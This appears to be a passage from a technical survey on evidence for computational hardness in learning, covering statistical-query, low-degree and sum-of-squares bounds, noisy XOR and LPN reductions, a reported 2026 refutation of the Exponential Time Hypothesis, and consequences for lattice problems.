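Some evidence for hardness comes from proofs, free of unproven assumptions, that a whole family of algorithms fails. One such family is the statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the examples and include gradient descent and L1 regression.

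The proof for sparse parities bounds how many parities one query can rule out. Each query returns, to within a tolerance, the average of some function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1. Compared with coin-toss labels, a parity changes this average by its correlation with a fixed function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform bits, so the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1. If the tolerance is 0.001, roughly the accuracy that a million examples provide, at most a million parities can change the average by more than the tolerance, and the query can rule out only those. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10^23 parities, so ruling them all out takes at least 2.6 × 10^17 queries.

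This bound is the same with or without noise, but without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from about 1,010 examples in roughly a billion steps. Gaussian elimination is the standard example of an efficient algorithm outside the statistical-query model. It adds individual examples exactly, while the model provides only approximate averages, which do not contain the necessary information. A statistical-query lower bound therefore does not establish that a problem is hard for all algorithms.

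Even with noise, a problem can be hard for statistical-query algorithms but solvable in polynomial time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman applied their parity algorithm to subsets of the first log n · log log n bits. There are more than polynomially many such subsets, so polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms fail, but their algorithm finds the correct subset in polynomial time even at a fixed noise rate. No similar shortcut is known for k-sparse parities whose bits may lie anywhere.

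The statistical-query model also overstates how hard it is to estimate tensors. Maleki and colleagues give the example of estimating a rank-one tensor with four indices, each of size p, from noisy samples. Statistical-query algorithms with polynomially many queries need about p³ samples if the tensor is symmetric and p⁴ if it is not, while spectral methods need only about p². For p = 100, that is a million samples in the symmetric case and a hundred million otherwise, compared with 10,000 for spectral methods.

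Noisy 3-XOR also takes more equations to solve with statistical queries than with another method. For a random hidden assignment, the answer to a single query typically changes by only about d^(−3/2). Chance fluctuations over m equations are about 1/√m, so a statistical-query algorithm needs m to be about d³. Comparing equations that have the same triple works at d^(3/2), because it uses pairs of equations instead of averages over single ones.

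### Low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares

The low-degree model does allow such comparisons, because it covers tests that compute a polynomial of limited degree in the data. For example, the product of the right-hand sides of two equations with the same triple is a polynomial of degree 2. The model also covers many spectral methods.

The lower bound for 3-XOR depends on how many equations it takes for the left-hand sides to cancel. In the example with six equations, the unknowns in equations 1, 2, 5 and 6 cancel, so the product of their right-hand sides carries information. A set of equations whose unknowns cancel is called an even cover. If the hidden assignment is random and every even cover contains more than T equations, any T right-hand sides in a planted instance are independent fair coin tosses. A polynomial of degree T in the right-hand sides then has the same average in planted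 and random instances.

Bangachev estimates that the smallest even cover among d^β random equations has about d^(3 − 2β) members, for β between 1 and 3/2. With d^1.4 equations, that is about d^0.2. The best known algorithms, which are based on Kikuchi matrices, use a level ℓ of the same order, so the lower bound closely matches them.

Even covers are this large because the equations expand, meaning that any small set of them contains many different unknowns. Each unknown in an even cover occurs at least twice, so a cover of s equations, which has 3s places for unknowns, contains at most 1.5s different ones. If every set of s ≤ T equations contains more than 1.5s different unknowns, no even cover has T or fewer equations.

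Expansion also implies sum-of-squares lower bounds. In 2001 Grigoriev proved that low-degree sum-of-squares relaxations cannot distinguish a random 3-XOR system from a satisfiable one. Barak later observed that the proof uses only expansion. The bound covers semidefinite relaxations such as the one for tensor completion, but again not Gaussian elimination, which quickly establishes that no assignment satisfies all the equations.

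For sparse parities, the obstacle to a low-degree test is simpler. For every hidden subset of k bits, the product of a label and fewer than k bits of its example averages zero. A polynomial of degree k or less therefore has the same average as it would if the labels were coin tosses. A polynomial of degree k + 1 can detect the parity, but it may need a term for each of the C(n, k) possible subsets.

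Bangachev argues that low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds are uninformative when the noise rate is an inverse power of d. They predict that 3-XOR is hard below d^(3/2) equations at every noise level, yet several efficient algorithms, all using Gaussian elimination, work there when noise is low. The sum-of-squares prediction concerns refutation, and these algorithms only distinguish planted from random instances, so the prediction is not strictly wrong. But the tensor lower bound of Foster and Risteski requires distinguishing to be hard, so a sum-of-squares bound supports it only indirectly.

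The models are more credible at a fixed noise rate. The product of many noisy right-hand sides is then almost uniformly random, so an algorithm would have to combine an enormous number of large even covers to detect the signal. Blum and colleagues do roughly this for LPN, but their running time is far above polynomial. Even at a fixed noise rate, the models can fail to capture what algorithms can do. The 2026 refutation algorithm for LPN by Kothari and colleagues surpasses the known sum-of-squares lower bounds.

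### Reductions among noisy-equation problems

Reductions lower the number of separate assumptions, but they do not prove that any of these problems is hard. Bresler and Harbuzova give the first reductions that trade off signal strength against the number of equations in noisy k-XOR.

Their basic step multiplies two equations that each have five of n unknowns and share exactly three. The shared unknowns cancel, leaving an equation with four unknowns. With n^(5/2) equations, there are about n⁵ pairs, and each pair shares three unknowns with probability of order 1/n³, so the step produces about n² new equations. At a fixed noise rate, known polynomial-time methods need n^(5/2) equations for five unknowns and n² for four, so the step maps the threshold for five unknowns to the threshold for four. The bias ρ becomes ρ², so if 5-XOR is hard for a slightly weak signal, 4-XOR is hard too.

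The same original equation can occur in many products, which would make their errors dependent. An algorithm for 4-XOR might then fail on the products even if it works on genuine instances. Bresler and Harbuzova choose which pairs of equations to multiply so that the products have almost exactly the same distribution as a genuine instance.

The reductions also help justify the separate assumption about weak signals behind the lower bound for tensor completion with more than d^(3/2) examples. For three unknowns per equation and data that cover nearly the whole table, this assumption follows from the hardness of k-XOR for some large k, with n^(k(1+ε)/2) equations and a signal just below the corresponding threshold. Here ε can be any fixed number between 0 and 1, but k depends on it. The reductions apply to distinguishing and to finding the hidden assignment, but not directly to refutation.

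For LPN, a simple reduction shows that no hidden subset is harder than a random one. The reduction chooses a random subset, computes its parity on every example and adds that parity to the label modulo 2. The new labels follow a uniformly random parity with the same noise. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) proves related results that derive strong average-case hardness from weaker average-case hardness.

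Such reductions still start from random examples. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* calls it a central open question whether the hardness of LPN can be based on a worst-case problem. Learning with errors (LWE), the version with a larger modulus used in some lower bounds for halfspaces, is better founded in this respect because its hardness can already be based on worst-case lattice problems.

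### Structured instances that are easy

Because expansion explains so many of the lower bounds, some researchers conjectured that expansion alone makes noisy k-XOR hard. In April 2026, *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou et al.) disproved strong forms of this conjecture. The paper constructs systems with nearly optimal expansion for which a polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish noisy right-hand sides from random ones, even when the noise flips a third of the bits.

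The construction gives each unknown a string of bits as its address. The addresses of the unknowns in each equation form an affine subspace, the solution set of a system of linear equations modulo 2, so the correct right-hand sides form a codeword of a Reed–Muller code, a list of all the values of a low-degree polynomial over bits. Known decoding methods correct random errors in such codes. An expander that Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan built for other purposes has the required structure.

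The system has N unknowns and 2^Θ(log²N) equations, and the number of unknowns in each equation is a power of log N. The running time is polynomial in the number of equations but not in N. Under a standard conjecture about Reed–Muller codes, a version with only polynomially many equations is also easy, but at a noise rate of N^(−c).

These systems have so much algebraic structure that the algorithm does not carry over to randomly chosen triples, so the lower bound for tensors, which uses random triples, is unaffected. But hardness arguments based only on expansion, or on the low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds that follow from it, are weaker than they seemed, because low-degree bounds predict exponential hardness for these easy systems. The systems are not symmetric enough for the formal low-degree conjecture to cover them, but Błasiok and colleagues report that a 2025 paper weakly refuted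 that conjecture too.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 a much better-known assumption turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

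They work for clauses of any fixed length and even count the satisfying assignments. Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page, self-contained proof by Mazor and Pass.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, log log n/√(log n) equals 1 at n = 65,536, so there is no saving. At n = 2^64 it is still 0.75. The new running time is far above polynomial, so it does not contradict P ≠ NP or the assumptions that rule out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-XOR and noisy parities. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog, adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

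Quantitative bounds derived from ETH lose their support. One is the sharper version of the sample gap from NP-hardness. Blanc and colleagues concluded, under a randomised form of ETH, that any learner with at most δn examples, for some constant δ > 0, takes time 2^Ω(n). This conclusion is false for formulas with three conditions per clause. A learner can read the formula from a single informative example and find the solution by running the new algorithm n times, fixing one variable each time. The total time is below 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough.

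Blanc and colleagues also gave a generalisation in which an efficient learner needs on the order of p(n) examples, for any chosen polynomial p, although the VC dimension is still 1. They assumed that some problems solvable in nondeterministic time p(n) require time 2^Ω(p(n)). Fortnow reports in his post a new simulation of nondeterministic Turing machines that contradicts this assumption too. The simulation does not affect the version based on NP-hardness, with O(log n) examples.

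Much of the sharper result can be recovered from an older hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990), under which no algorithm solves formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. They prove it equivalent to the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L, and extend the equivalence to randomised algorithms. The new algorithms do not contradict the hypothesis, because their exponent exceeds n^(1−ε) for every constant ε > 0 once n is large enough.

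Under the randomised form of this hypothesis, the theorem of Blanc and colleagues still implies that polynomial-time learners need more than L^(1−ε) examples, while about L are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For L = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 250,000 examples and the upper bound about 1,000,000, ignoring constants. Brunner and colleagues also describe an October 2026 note on learning theory after the refutation, in which Xiaoyu Li proposes a finer family of hypotheses. Each rules out randomised algorithms with running time 2^(L/(log L)^c) for a particular c. The new algorithms refute the hypotheses with c < 1/2 and leave the rest open.

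### Comparison with noisy parities

Researchers already knew that LPN can be solved in less than exponential time, so assumptions about LPN allow for such savings. The table lists each exponent divided by n, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants.

| Problem and number of examples | Exponent | n = 2^16 | n = 2^64 | n = 2^256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | n·log log n/√(log n) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
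| LPN, 2^O(n/log n) examples | n/log n | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| LPN, n^(1+γ) examples | n/log log n | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for LPN thus saves more than the new algorithm for 3-SAT, but it needs a very large number of examples. By these formulas, Lyubashevsky's exponent, in the last row, is larger than the new one for 3-SAT only when n exceeds 2^65,536. Neither LPN method works with a number of examples proportional to n.

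The new algorithm does not obviously help in that case. Each LPN equation contains about n/2 unknowns, and writing it with short clauses adds about as many auxiliary variables. For n = 1,000 and 2,000 examples, the formula has about a million variables, and solving it takes far longer than checking all 2^1,000 subsets. Even an encoding with n·log n variables would be too large. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out the same limit for several graph problems.

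All the running times in the table eventually exceed 2^(n^β) for every β < 1, so they are consistent with the assumption that Rohatgi and colleagues use for sequence models. Daniely's assumption for halfspaces also allows for better algorithms. For K = 10,000, and with the constant in its exponent set to 1, it requires random K-XOR to be hard with about n^921 equations, while known polynomial-time methods need about n^5,000. A method that needed only n^2,500 equations would not contradict it. ETH is stricter, because reducing the exponent of the running time by any factor that grows with n would refute it.

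### A faster algorithm for sparse systems

The refutation directly affects noisy 3-XOR with few equations. At η = 0.1, about 9d equations are enough for exhaustive search, which takes about 2^d steps, but the search can instead be written as a satisfiability problem.

1. Give each equation an error bit, which is 1 if the assignment violates the equation. This takes a few clauses with four variables each.
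2. Add a circuit that counts the error bits. Counting 9d bits takes a number of gates proportional to d, and each gate adds one variable and a few short clauses.
3. Require the count to be at most 30% of the number of equations.

The resulting formula has O(d) variables and is satisfiable exactly when some assignment satisfies at least 70% of the equations. The new algorithm therefore distinguishes planted from random systems in time 2^O(d·log log d/√(log d)). An unsatisfiable formula also refutes the system, since no assignment then satisfies 70% of the equations. The construction works for arbitrary triples and labels, so it gives the same speedup for empirical risk minimisation over the sign tensors a ⊗ a ⊗ a.

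Methods based on Kikuchi matrices do not cover this case. With m equations, they run in roughly d^(d³/m²) time, which improves on exhaustive search only when m exceeds about d·√(log d).

### Lattice problems

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, also applies the theorem behind the refutation to a lattice problem, Ring-LWE. In this variant of LWE, algebraic structure ties the random vectors together, so a formula of nearly linear size can describe the equations. For secrets made of bits and errors spread over W consecutive integers, the attack takes less than exponential time if log W grows more slowly than √(log n). The halfspace bounds don't meet this condition because they use errors of order √n, for which log W is about half of log n. They also use independent random vectors, and a direct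 encoding of those has on the order of n² variables. According to the document, the attack would beat conventional ones only at astronomical sizes.

In September 2026, before the refutation, Hu proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that LWE with independent vectors can be solved from barely more than n examples, in a running time similar to that of Lin and Vasudevan's algorithm. Hu's algorithm requires either errors smaller than any power of n or a modulus larger than any polynomial. Like Lin and Vasudevan's, it does not contradict the assumption behind the halfspace bounds.

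At the end of November 2026, Anthropic posted quantum algorithms for structured lattices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that they solve Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, n^(polylog n), with constants that make them impractical. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

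The lower bounds for halfspaces do not assume that these structured problems are hard. However, part of the confidence in ordinary LWE comes from reductions that assume worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, as Vardi notes for the LWE assumptions behind hardness results for other classes. A fast quantum algorithm for general lattices would remove that support, but it would not by itself give a fast classical algorithm for learning halfspaces.
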